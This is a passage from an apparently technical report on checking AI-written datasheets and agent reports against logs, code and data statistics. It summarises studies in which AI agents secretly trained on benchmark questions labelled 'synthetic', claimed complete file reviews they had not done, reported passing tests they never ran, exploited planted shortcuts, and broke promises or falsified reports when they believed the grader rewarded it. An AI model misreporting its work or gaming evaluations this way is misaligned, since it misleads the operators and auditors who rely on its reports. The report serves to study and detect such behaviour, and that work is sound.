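The best evidence of the judgement is the reasoning that the model wrote just before the report. The datasheet conflicts with that reasoning if the model wrote that 200 posts remained unsearched but then reported searching all 500. Xiao and colleagues don't accept a summary of the reasoning or a later explanation as direct evidence, and they give a verdict of "inconclusive" when the evidence is inadequate. Even the original reasoning can be incomplete. They cite a model that tried to upload data to an outside server although its reasoning described answering without tools.

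This definition covers only explicit claims, so a collector that judged the missing 200 posts important and said nothing about them would not have an honesty bug. A conflict between a collector's judgement and its report also doesn't show whether the collector intended to deceive. The missing fact matters equally to someone deciding whether to use the dataset, whatever the cause of the omission. Intent matters more to an operator who has to choose a remedy or decide whether to use the collector again.

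### Test questions in the training data

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to autonomous data collection. It gave each agent a small base model, a benchmark, one graphics processor and ten hours to train the model to do well on that benchmark. The agents received no training data, so they assembled their own by searching the web and writing examples. The instructions banned them from training on the benchmark's questions or answers. Another AI agent then read the code from each run and judged whether the training data was contaminated. A flagged run received the base model's original score.

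The judge raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, received 12 of them in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but the second-ranked agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags.

Some contamination was plausibly an honest mistake. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on part of BFCL, a test of whether models can call software functions correctly. The hosting site labels that part "train", though it contains the evaluation questions. Opus 4.6 used a public coding dataset that includes problems derived from HumanEval, a programming test. A system could name either source correctly in a datasheet and still wrongly report that the data contained no test questions.

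Other cases are harder to explain as mistakes. Agents copied test questions into their data preparation scripts and labeled them "synthetic", which implies that the agents had written new examples. Language models also invent values in dataset cards, but here the agents were describing data they had handled themselves. They sometimes disclosed the copying in code comments. In one script, Opus 4.6 identified its examples as "EXACT BFCL sample 69 and 70 prompts with correct answers". MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from GPQA, a science test, and wrote that it was repeating them "to overfit to GPQA".

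In another case, Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of functions from test questions but kept their logic, documentation and tests. Rank and colleagues call this an attempt to obscure the contamination. The new names do prevent an exact match while leaving the problems unchanged, but the agent could also have been trying to write new problems and doing it poorly. Under the standard Xiao and colleagues propose, the code alone would not be enough to determine whether the agent was honest.

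Agents also used the tests without copying them. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training data aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the files of HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and wrote examples to match its themes and marking criteria. A datasheet could truthfully state that such data contains no test questions but omit that the agent used the test to create it. The automated training system that Liu and colleagues describe has a broader ban that also covers rewritten questions, marking criteria and the prompts used to generate data.

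Some agents disclosed what they had done. Gemini 3 Pro changed a model's configuration to get around a fixed setting in the evaluation and said so in its final message. Kimi K2.5 broke the rules by submitting a ready-made model instead of training one, but acknowledged this in the script's documentation.

The 23 flags may over-represent runs in which the agent admitted to copying in a comment, because such comments make contamination easy to detect. The judge may have missed better-disguised copies, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have flagged runs without contamination. The count is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the agents contaminated their data.

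### Incomplete file reviews

A collector often has to inspect many files before deciding what to include. OverclaimBench tests how accurately agents report on similar work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as checking mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. They also asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The files were small enough to fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

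Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and confirmed that a model could find them when it read only the relevant files. After each run, software used a lenient test to determine which files the agent had opened, counting a file if the transcript contained even one line found nowhere else in the collection. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files.

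| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed the gap | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened without disclosing it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Of the 1,140 runs, 67.9% were incomplete. In 80.4% of those, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more, but readers of their reports knew that the review was incomplete.

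The models' reports misled readers in different ways. Grok 4.6 left files unopened in 82 of its 100 runs. Its reports explicitly claimed a complete review in eight of those runs and didn't disclose the gap in another 54. When Claude Opus 5 left files unopened, its reports always either disclosed the gap or made a false claim. An auditor who checked only whether a datasheet's statements were true would therefore miss most of the misleading reports from a model like Grok 4.6. To find omissions, the auditor also has to check whether the datasheet mentions each important gap shown in the log.

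Delegating work to subagents did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them increased the share of reviews that covered every file. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, misleading reports became more common for the Claude models and did not become significantly less common for the GPT models. A collector that assigns sources to subagents could have a similar problem if the agent writing the datasheet assumes that the subagents finished their work.

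These rates probably don't apply to every review task. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and chose large sets of files with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the lenient standard understates how much the agents left unread. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

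### Reports from real coding sessions

OverclaimBench used artificial tasks, but reports from everyday work are also a poor guide to what agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. For each session with a final report, they calculated

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report mentions ÷ all logged actions)

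Reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions, so a typical report mentioned about one action in eleven. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so an incomplete report was only a weak sign that something had gone wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to determine how many of the reports' claims were true. Simple rules matched some claims to log entries, for example when both named the same file, and a language model judged most of the rest. On a sample of 99 claims, the model found support in the log for 66, while a human found support for only 36. The human rejected 37 claims that the model had accepted and accepted seven that the model had rejected. Because the model was lenient, they drew no conclusions from the overall rate of unsupported claims it found.

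The sample included only claims that the rules could not settle, so it doesn't show that most claims in agents' reports are false. The judge was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but an operator who has one language model check another's datasheet could have the same bias in their results. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge an easier task, because software had already established which files the agent had opened.

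Many unsupported claims were about outcomes for which the agent had not taken the necessary action. According to one report, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the text of the test files without running them. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. A datasheet would have the same error if it described the data as free of duplicates when the collector never ran a script to find them.

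The study also suggests that reports can reflect the original plan instead of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading or writing, and measured how much of the report's sequence appeared in the other two. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55).

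Part of that correlation follows from the measure's definition. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the report can't be closer to the plan than to the log. The hazard is still plausible for data collection. A collector that planned to sample 20 archives equally and found half of them closed might describe the planned sample in its datasheet. The harness should therefore label the plan as a plan and store it separately from the record of what happened.

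### Problems that appeared in the agents' own notes

In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a planted file ran unwanted code during a routine data-processing task in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the agent's final report did not mention the security problem. In three reports, the agent denied that the code had run, including one from a trial in which independent records showed that it had run 19 times. Some of the agents may not have realised that the code had run, so these figures can't separate mistakes from knowing omissions.

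In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) give a better indication of what agents had noticed. They asked seven agents to build prediction models from tables of data that contained a planted shortcut. In one task, every row of the public test had near-copies in the training data with the same answer, so an agent could look up answers instead of learning to predict them. Looking up answers raised the public score but did not work on a hidden test.

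Two model judges agreed that the agent had cheated in 681 runs. In 42.7% of these, the agent identified the shortcut in its writing but presented it as a successful method, and in another 16.6% it questioned whether the method was valid. The agent can't have been unaware of the shortcut in those cases. Because it did describe the shortcut in the first group, a datasheet written the same way might mention near-copies of test rows as a strength. A careful reader could spot the problem, but someone who checked only the list of limitations would miss it.

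Prasad and colleagues also told agents in half of the runs to avoid such shortcuts and to report any they suspected. The cheating rate fell by only 6.2 percentage points. In matched pairs of runs where the agent cheated both with and without the instruction, the instruction raised the share in which it explicitly questioned the method from 9.7% to 26.5%. That improves the documentation, even though the submitted work was no better. An operator should therefore ask agents directly about known problems, but can't take silence as evidence that there were none.

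### The incentive to leave out defects

A collector has a reason to omit a defect if it receives a reward when the operator accepts its dataset. Let G be the average reward that it loses by disclosing the defect, q the chance that someone catches the omission, and C the penalty if that happens. Disclosure pays only when

q × C > G

Suppose the collecting system gets 10 points if its dataset is accepted, and disclosing a defect lowers the chance of acceptance from 90% to 60%. Disclosure then lowers its expected score by 3 points. If auditors catch one omission in ten, the penalty for a caught omission has to exceed 30 points to make disclosure the better choice. Rejecting the dataset after an audit would be too weak a penalty, because it takes away only the 10 points for acceptance.

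Resetting the score of a contaminated run has the same weakness. If honest training would improve the score by h and contaminated training by c, and auditors catch contamination with probability q, contamination still gives a higher expected improvement when (1 − q) × c > h. When contamination doubles the improvement, the reset removes the incentive only if auditors catch at least half of the cases. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for models that handle several kinds of data, such as images and text, also resets flagged runs to the base model's score. Its reported audit covers one selected run per benchmark, although the final score averages three runs.

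Contamination could raise scores by a large amount. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports an average score of 27.9% for the best agent, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers trained.

A collector can misreport its work without calculating during a run that it would benefit. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader receives only the final report, a convincing claim of complete work may score higher than an admission of a gap. Smyth and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their results. Another is that the training tasks were easy enough for the model to finish everything it reported, so training never taught it the difference between doing the work and claiming to have done it. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

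*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

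The models were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, the late version's behaviour again depended much more on the grader than the early version's did.

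In these experiments, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader and observed the effect, which gives evidence about motive that a log can't provide. A collector with the same tendency might disclose defects when it expected reviewers to reward candour and hide them when it expected reviewers to want a clean dataset. But the results come from one training run of an old model, and the extra training may have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also caution that their tasks were much shorter and simpler than real autonomous research.

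Operators can reduce the collector's incentive to hide defects by letting it repair those it reports, instead of rejecting the whole dataset. They can also compare random datasheet entries with the log to increase the chance of detection. Rewarding every disclosed limitation would be a mistake because the collector could fill the field with generic warnings.

### Reasons for caution about datasheets

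The low share of actions mentioned in coding reports is partly unavoidable. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had a median of 59 actions, while the reports had a median of four claims. A report that listed every action would be as long as the log and no easier to read. A missing action therefore counts as an omission here only if the reader needed to know about it.

This objection is weaker for datasheets, because the questions in a datasheet specify much of what the reader needs to know. Readers don't expect a datasheet to describe each of 90,000 downloads. But if the collector failed to fetch 30,000 other pages, its answer about how it collected the data is incomplete unless it mentions those failures.

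Forgetting may explain some apparent dishonesty. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged after about two and a half hours that it could not use OpenAI's paid interface to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed training attempts, it did so. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the model's context by then. A collector could lose the record of a failed check in the same way and report in good faith that the check had passed. The log would still show an overclaim, but the remedy would be to give the model the relevant log entries when it writes the report rather than to penalise it. Limited context is a less convincing explanation for the overclaims in OverclaimBench, where all the files in a scenario fitted in the model's context window.

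The most important objection is that a datasheet is a different document, written under different instructions. Its fixed questions could prompt a collector to disclose facts that a coding agent would leave out of a short closing message, and software can supply many of the answers without the model. Yet OverclaimBench asked explicitly about the scope of the review and still got misleading answers. Data collection can also take longer than these reviews and involve more subjective choices. The studies give good reason to check a collector's datasheet, but their percentages are not estimates of how often one will be wrong.

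### A direct test

Curation-Bench, in which agents select training data from a fixed pool, would be a good starting point for a direct test because its harness already stores the scripts, selections and scores. A researcher could add the following steps.

1. Plant defects in the pool, such as benchmark questions under an innocent name, a source whose terms prohibit model training, posts containing home addresses, and a batch of files too large to check in the time allowed.
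2. Have the collector build a dataset and answer the standard datasheet questions, while the harness records everything that enters the model's context.
3. Use software to establish which defects entered the dataset and whether the collector had seen evidence of each one.
4. Have people judge whether the datasheet discloses each defect, without telling them which instructions the collector received.

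The main result would be

disclosure rate = defects disclosed ÷ defects in the dataset that the collector had seen evidence of

Defects that the collector never saw would count separately, because omitting them would be a mistake. False claims that it had checked for those defects would also count separately. Some pools should contain no planted defects, to test whether the collector issues the same warnings regardless of the data.

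The test should also score exact figures as well as labels. The overlap audit that Kang and colleagues built into Curation-Bench compares the selected data with eight test sets. The agent must revise the selection if exact matches reach 10% or near-copies reach 20%, but the audit returns "clean" if exact matches stay below 5% and near-copies below 10%. A collector could therefore report a clean audit while omitting that the exact-match rate for one test set was 4%.

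The researcher would measure the incentive by varying what the collector is told about the datasheet's purpose. One group of collectors would be told that reviewers use it to accept or reject the dataset, another that it goes into an archive, and a third that an auditor will compare it with the log. The researcher would also have a different model, which took no part in the collection, write the datasheet from the same records. If that model left out just as much, the omissions would more likely come from a general weakness in summarising than from the collector protecting its own work.

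The test would need many runs. If collectors disclose about 60% of the defects they see, estimating the difference between two groups to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 185 defects per group, assuming the defects are independent. The real number would be higher, because a collector that hides one defect in a run may hide the others. The planted defects would also have to look ordinary, since a collector that recognised the test might disclose more than it would in normal use.

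## Checking the document against the collection code

When a script selected the data, an auditor can compare the datasheet with the script rule by rule. Dataset Factory, the service that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka observed in November 2026, is the closest thing to a field test of this check. One of its datasets included a false statement about how the code had selected the rows, and an automated reviewer accepted it.

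### How Dataset Factory works

The service supplies a small research group with unfamiliar prediction tasks made from public records. Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a medical device will be recalled within five years. The dataset comes with the code that built it and evidence of its source and licence. A README file and a structured description serve as the datasheet.

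| Stage | What a language model does | What fixed software does |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searches the web for a source and proposes the task, the population and the available features | Checks for missing fields and duplicate tasks |
| Construction | Writes the code that builds the dataset, but cannot run it | Runs the code on a temporary machine, checks the files and fits a simple baseline model |
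| Review | Compares the code with the task description, then accepts, rejects or asks for a repair | Enforces its own checks, which the reviewer cannot waive |
| Publication | Nothing | Uploads the files to GitHub and Hugging Face, then downloads them anonymously to verify them |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did all the language model work. A standing policy let the software publish any dataset that passed the checks on its files, its meaning and its distribution, so no person approved individual releases. People did change how the service reached the model and repair the service's budget accounting. The records that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka inspected show no manual changes to the choice of sources, the construction, the labels or the acceptance decisions.

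Over 81.53 hours, 54 candidates completed discovery and 14 became published datasets. Most of the others failed because their code never completed a successful build. The estimated running cost was $2.73 to $2.74 per published dataset, including failed attempts but not development or human labour. An hour of a specialist's time would cost many times as much, which makes a model reviewer attractive.

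The reviewer gave 37 verdicts: 14 acceptances, 21 requests for repair and two rejections.

### How a false selection rule passed review

The faulty dataset uses records from SBIR, a programme through which US government agencies fund research by small firms. Its question is whether a firm's first Phase I award leads to a Phase II award from the same agency within four fiscal years. The error got through in five steps.

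1. The published selection rule stated that "no outcome field is used to select rows."
2. For each firm, the code looked at the same agency's award records for the four years after the first award.
3. If a record in those years had an unknown phase, the code marked the firm as ambiguous and dropped it.
4. The reviewer received the complete code, a description of the population and an instruction to compare the two. It did not receive the full selection rule.
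5. The reviewer noted that the code excluded firms with unknown phases, replied "Population matches the rule" and accepted the dataset without asking for changes.

Suppose a firm won its first award in 2015 and has a 2017 record with no phase. The code drops the firm, which is defensible because the 2017 award might have been Phase II, making a "no" label wrong. But this exclusion depends on information that nobody had in 2015. The dataset tests predictions only on firms whose later records turned out to be clear, and a user who trusted the selection rule would not know this.

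Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not measure how much the exclusion changes prediction scores. The dataset's own list of limitations mentions some exclusions, so the documentation also contradicted itself.

Using the dataset did not expose the problem either. Separate agents running Claude Fable 5.2 completed prediction experiments on all 12 datasets they received, including this one. A dataset's files can be usable even when its documentation misdescribes the population.

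### What the release documents disclosed

Fable 5.2 also reviewed the same 12 datasets before the experiments were scored and found the contradiction. It listed eight concerns (points that might make the data wrong or misleading) and six conditions that users needed to observe. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then checked whether the release documents had mentioned each one.

| Type of finding | Stated | Partly stated | Not found | Total |
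|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Conditions of use | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

For example, the documents stated the condition that a dataset on hazardous railway releases uses fields from reports written after the accidents, but omitted the concern that a medical device could count as never recalled if its recall had no date. The builder probably had to understand the conditions to write the task at all, but it may never have considered the concerns, so it did not necessarily omit them knowingly.

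These counts come from one service, one production model and less than four days of operation. The Fable reviews covered 12 of the 14 datasets and did not include the raw source files or the rows held out for testing. A concern is also not a proven error. The counts therefore cannot be used to calculate a defect rate, and nobody knows how many of the datasets are valid.

### Matching rules and statements in both directions

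Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka propose giving the reviewer the complete selection rule and requiring every inclusion rule in the code to match it, but they have not tested this. A similar check could be used for a datasheet.

1. List every step in the code that can add or remove an item, and the fields that it reads. Include less obvious steps, such as joining two tables and losing the rows that don't match, or skipping a file that causes an error.
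2. List every statement in the datasheet about what the dataset includes or leaves out.
3. Match each step to a statement, and each statement to a step.
4. Flag every conflict and everything without a match on either side.

A statement like "no outcome field is used to select rows" is a claim about every step, so the reviewer has to test each step against it rather than look for a single matching line of code. In the SBIR dataset, the list from the first step would have been enough to reveal the conflict, because the exclusion and the label both use the phase of later awards.

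The closest task with measured results is comparing a research paper with its code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, tested 22 models on 92 real mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of them. Models were best at noticing that the code lacked a step described in the paper, and worst at noticing that the paper left out an important step in the code. A model can check the code for each step in the paper, but code contains many details that no paper needs to mention. A datasheet that fails to disclose a filter in the collection code has this harder kind of error.

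Most of the mismatches that the better models reported were real. In a sample of reported mismatches beyond the 92 already known, 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were real. A flag is therefore worth taking seriously, but a review without flags is only weak evidence that the document matches the code. When the models received the code without the paper, they found about half as many mismatches. The Dataset Factory reviewer had a similar but smaller disadvantage, since it lacked only part of the document.

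Searching in both directions helps. In *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), some agents took claims from the paper and looked for them in the code, while others took steps from the code and looked for them in the paper. The study used the same collection of real mismatches.

| Method, using GPT-5.4 | Known mismatches found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads both | 58.7% | 91.5% |
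| One agent, told to search both ways | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents search both ways | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Full Dude system | 80.4% | 93.7% |

The full system adds a filter that discards trivial code steps, and a dialogue in which one agent clarifies what the paper says before another judges the code. A datasheet check should use the filter cautiously, because such a filter might have discarded the SBIR exclusion, which looked like routine handling of missing data. Any step that changes which items are in the dataset should stay on the list, even if it looks minor. Software can then count the items each step removed, so a person can start with the largest removals.

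The reviewer also needs the run log, since a script can describe a full dataset while the run used only part of it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports this problem in two systems that carry out research automatically. One of them tested a method on a subset of the data in one run and on invented data in another, and neither of the papers it wrote disclosed this. A model checking for four kinds of methodological fault was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, which is about as good as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. With the logs and code, it still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault.

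If a language model chose the items by reading them, there are no coded rules to list. The reviewer can compare the datasheet with the model's instructions, but the instructions only show what the model was told to do.

### When a second model is an independent check

The review that found the SBIR contradiction used a model from a different developer and had the full selection rule, which the original review lacked. The case therefore cannot show which difference mattered. Because the original review material survives, a researcher could rerun the review many times with each model, both with and without the full rule. If DeepSeek usually caught the conflict when it had the rule, that would suggest the original review missed it because the rule was incomplete, and that other models given the same material would probably have missed it too.

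A model reviewing its own work may miss many of its errors. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models rewrote old code and then judged whether the new version behaved the same way. They approved 83 of the 262 rewrites in which they had changed the behaviour by mistake. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. A model's error rate did not predict how many of its errors it would catch.

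*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests that review helps most when the model that wrote the code has done little checking itself. Dataset Factory's builder could not run its code, so it probably left many errors for a reviewer to find.

A model from another developer can catch different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than an independent one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session. The study is small, and Song could not verify the records of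 the Claude reviews against the original output.

The value of a second reviewer depends on how often both miss the same error. If they miss fractions m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, the fraction that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

In Song's comparison, Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. Both models missed the same 43.3% of errors, compared with the 35.9% expected if their misses were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.31. The second review still helped, but less than expected from their separate miss rates.

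The overlap can be larger between leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, although the models come from three developers. With that correlation, the two reviewers in Song's comparison would both have missed 49% of the errors. Pairing a leading model with a weaker open-weight one gave a correlation of 0.07, but the weaker model may still be a poor reviewer because it can make many errors of its own.

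Adding more reviewers has limited value for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to comparing a datasheet statement with a rule. On the main dataset, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones, and when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The exact rate may not carry over, because people disagreed about many of the sentences and the models are now old.

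Agreement between the writer and the reviewer is especially weak evidence when both make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. A judge may also be lenient for other reasons, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found with reports from coding agents.

An operator can test what a reviewer misses by planting mismatches in copies of old datasheets and counting how many it catches. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also tested their models on 543 mismatches that GPT-5 had planted, and the models' ranking was close to their ranking on real mismatches (correlation 0.94). But the planted mismatches were easier to find, so this test is better for choosing a reviewer than for estimating how many errors it will miss.

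Even a perfect comparison shows only that the datasheet and the code agree, and both can contain the same misread licence. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a similar problem with reports of scientific results. Fixed software flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own records, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong figure appeared throughout. A model from a different developer than the one that wrote the code flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code.

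Dong also tested both kinds of check on small data tables with data cards. Fixed checks written from the card found 92 of 140 planted faults, the model found 65, and together they found 112. The model missed every case of duplicated rows or shuffled values. Finding these faults requires comparing many rows, which statistical checks are better suited to do.

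## Checking the document against statistics computed from the data

A datasheet can match the collection code and still be wrong about the data, because code sometimes fails to do what its author intended. An auditor with the finished files can check the datasheet by counting what is in them, without the collector's cooperation. Simple counts have exposed false statements in human-written documentation.

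### Audits that contradicted the documentation

BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books that Google used to train BERT and OpenAI used to train early GPT models. Its makers described it as 11,038 free books of more than 20,000 words each. For *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) obtained the files and wrote the datasheet BookCorpus lacked. They found only 7,185 different books, because 2,930 appeared between two and five times. They also found 655 files below the minimum length and 98 empty ones.

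The makers' published count of 984,846,357 words exactly matched a version of the corpus with one sentence per line. An auditor who checked only the total would have found nothing wrong. The separate book files contained about 173 million fewer words, a difference that Bandy and Vincent could not fully explain.

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets, assessing each language within a dataset separately, and found that similar errors still occur. One dataset's paper described 986 Hausa items, but the public release had 300. Another project advertised 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that did not exist. Four Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets, so adding up their sizes would count some text several times.

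Onuoha and colleagues found some problems that counting would not have revealed. Descriptions of two datasets implied that native speakers had written the text, but people had written it in English and software had translated it. The evidence was in the datasets' own methodology sections. A language-identification program would have given the text the same label either way.

Licences also need checking against outside sources. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), annotators working with legal experts traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their authors. They looked for licences that covered the data rather than the accompanying code, and applied the strictest terms when there were several. On GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70% of the licences were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the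 author's own licence, and the site's version was often more permissive. The audit reduced the unspecified share to 30%, so many of the missing licences existed elsewhere. A collector that copies licences from hosting pages will reproduce these errors.

A dataset's text can contradict its licence entry. In BookCorpus, Bandy and Vincent found 788 copies of a sentence telling readers who had not bought the book to buy their own copy. Searching a new dataset for such notices is easy, but a dataset without them may still be under copyright.

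Most large web datasets came with few claims about their contents that statistics could contradict. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran 16 analyses on ten collections and mainly found undocumented properties. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open reproduction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA, were duplicates. C4, the web corpus with the word blocklist, had no exact duplicates, as its makers intended, but it had clusters of near-identical pages generated from templates. Elazar and colleagues noticed these clusters because unusually many documents had exactly the same length.

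### Turning sentences into tests

An auditor can test a datasheet claim if it gives a number, a unit and a population, as in "92% of documents are in English." "Mostly English" is too vague to test. The auditor then chooses a tool, measures how often it is wrong, and sets a tolerance before running it on the dataset. The collector should have no part in these steps. The auditor should also confirm that the files match the hashes in the manifest, since otherwise the test may cover a different version of the data.

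The tolerances below are suggested starting points, not published standards.

| Claim in the datasheet | Measure | Tolerance | Known error of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 documents | Number of records, empty records and different hashes | None | None for records; token counts vary with the tokeniser |
| 92% English | Share of documents that a language identifier labels English | 2 percentage points after correction | Measure on hand-labelled documents; short and mixed-language texts are hardest |
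| No website supplies over 5% | Share per web domain, by documents and by tokens | None | Misses text that one site copied from another |
| Text from 2024 to 2026 | Share of dated items inside the period | 1% outside it; none dated after retrieval | Page dates may be wrong or missing; report undated items separately |
| No duplicates | Repeated hashes, then near-copies | None exact; 1% near-copies | A hash misses copies that differ by one character |
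| No phone numbers | Pattern matches, with 100 checked by hand | No confirmed cases | 8% of matches were false in C4, 93% in LAION-2B-en |
| No machine-written text | Share that a detector flags | 2 points after correction, or the margin of error if larger | Measure on text of known origin; varies with the generating model |
| No test questions | Word-sequence overlap with each test set | No confirmed cases | Misses paraphrases and translations |

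The measured size of a dataset can depend on the tool used to count it. Dodge and colleagues reported 156 billion tokens for C4, while Elazar and colleagues counted 153.6 billion. Both counted about 365 million documents, so the gap of about 1.5% probably comes from splitting the text into tokens differently. A datasheet that gives a token count should therefore name the tokeniser.

The phone number figures come from hand checks of 100 random matches in each collection. Elazar and colleagues' patterns worked well on C4's web pages, but in LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions, nearly every match was some other string of digits. These checks measured false alarms but not missed numbers. An auditor can estimate how many numbers a pattern misses by planting invented phone numbers in various national formats in a copy of the data and counting how many the pattern finds.

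Detectors of languages or machine-written text need a correction, because they make errors in both directions. Suppose a detector flags a share q of the dataset. If it catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, the true share is

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

For example, a detector that catches 80% of machine-written documents and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones might flag 8% of a dataset. The corrected share of machine-written documents is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. If the auditor estimated the 5% from only 400 human-written documents, its margin of error is about two points, and the corrected share could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. The auditor could not then rule out a datasheet figure of either 2% or 6%.

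The detector's error rates also have to be measured on text similar to the dataset. If the collector used a newer model than any the detector was trained or tested on, the detector may catch far fewer machine-generated items. The run log is a better source where it exists, because the harness can record each item a model wrote.

False positives distort the counts for rare languages most. If 0.5% of a dataset is in Hausa and the language identifier mislabels 0.5% of the other documents as Hausa, about half of the "Hausa" documents will be in another language. Many documents also mix languages. In one Kenyan dataset that Onuoha and colleagues audited, only about 8% of the passages were purely in Swahili, so the datasheet has to define what counts as a Swahili document.

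### Overlap with test sets

The usual test for contamination compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Let Gₙ(t) be the set of n-grams in a test question t, and Gₙ(d) the set in a training document d. Then

overlap(t, d) = |Gₙ(t) ∩ Gₙ(d)| ÷ |Gₙ(t)|

The score is 1 if every n-gram in the question also appears in the document and 0 if none does. The auditor takes the highest score for each question across all documents and reads the matches above a threshold such as 0.5.

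The question "A train travels 60 miles in 90 minutes. What is its average speed?" has 13 words and therefore nine 5-grams. An exact copy has an overlap of 1. Changing 60 to 80 and 90 to 75 alters seven of the nine 5-grams, so the overlap falls to 0.22, although the solution method is the same. The paraphrase "Ninety minutes after setting off, a train has covered 60 miles. How fast was it going on average?" has an overlap of 0, although the answer is the same.

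N-gram matching misses paraphrases because each n-gram has to match in full. Changing every fifth word of a text is enough to alter all its 5-grams. A smaller n catches more rewording but also produces more false alarms, because unrelated documents often share short phrases.

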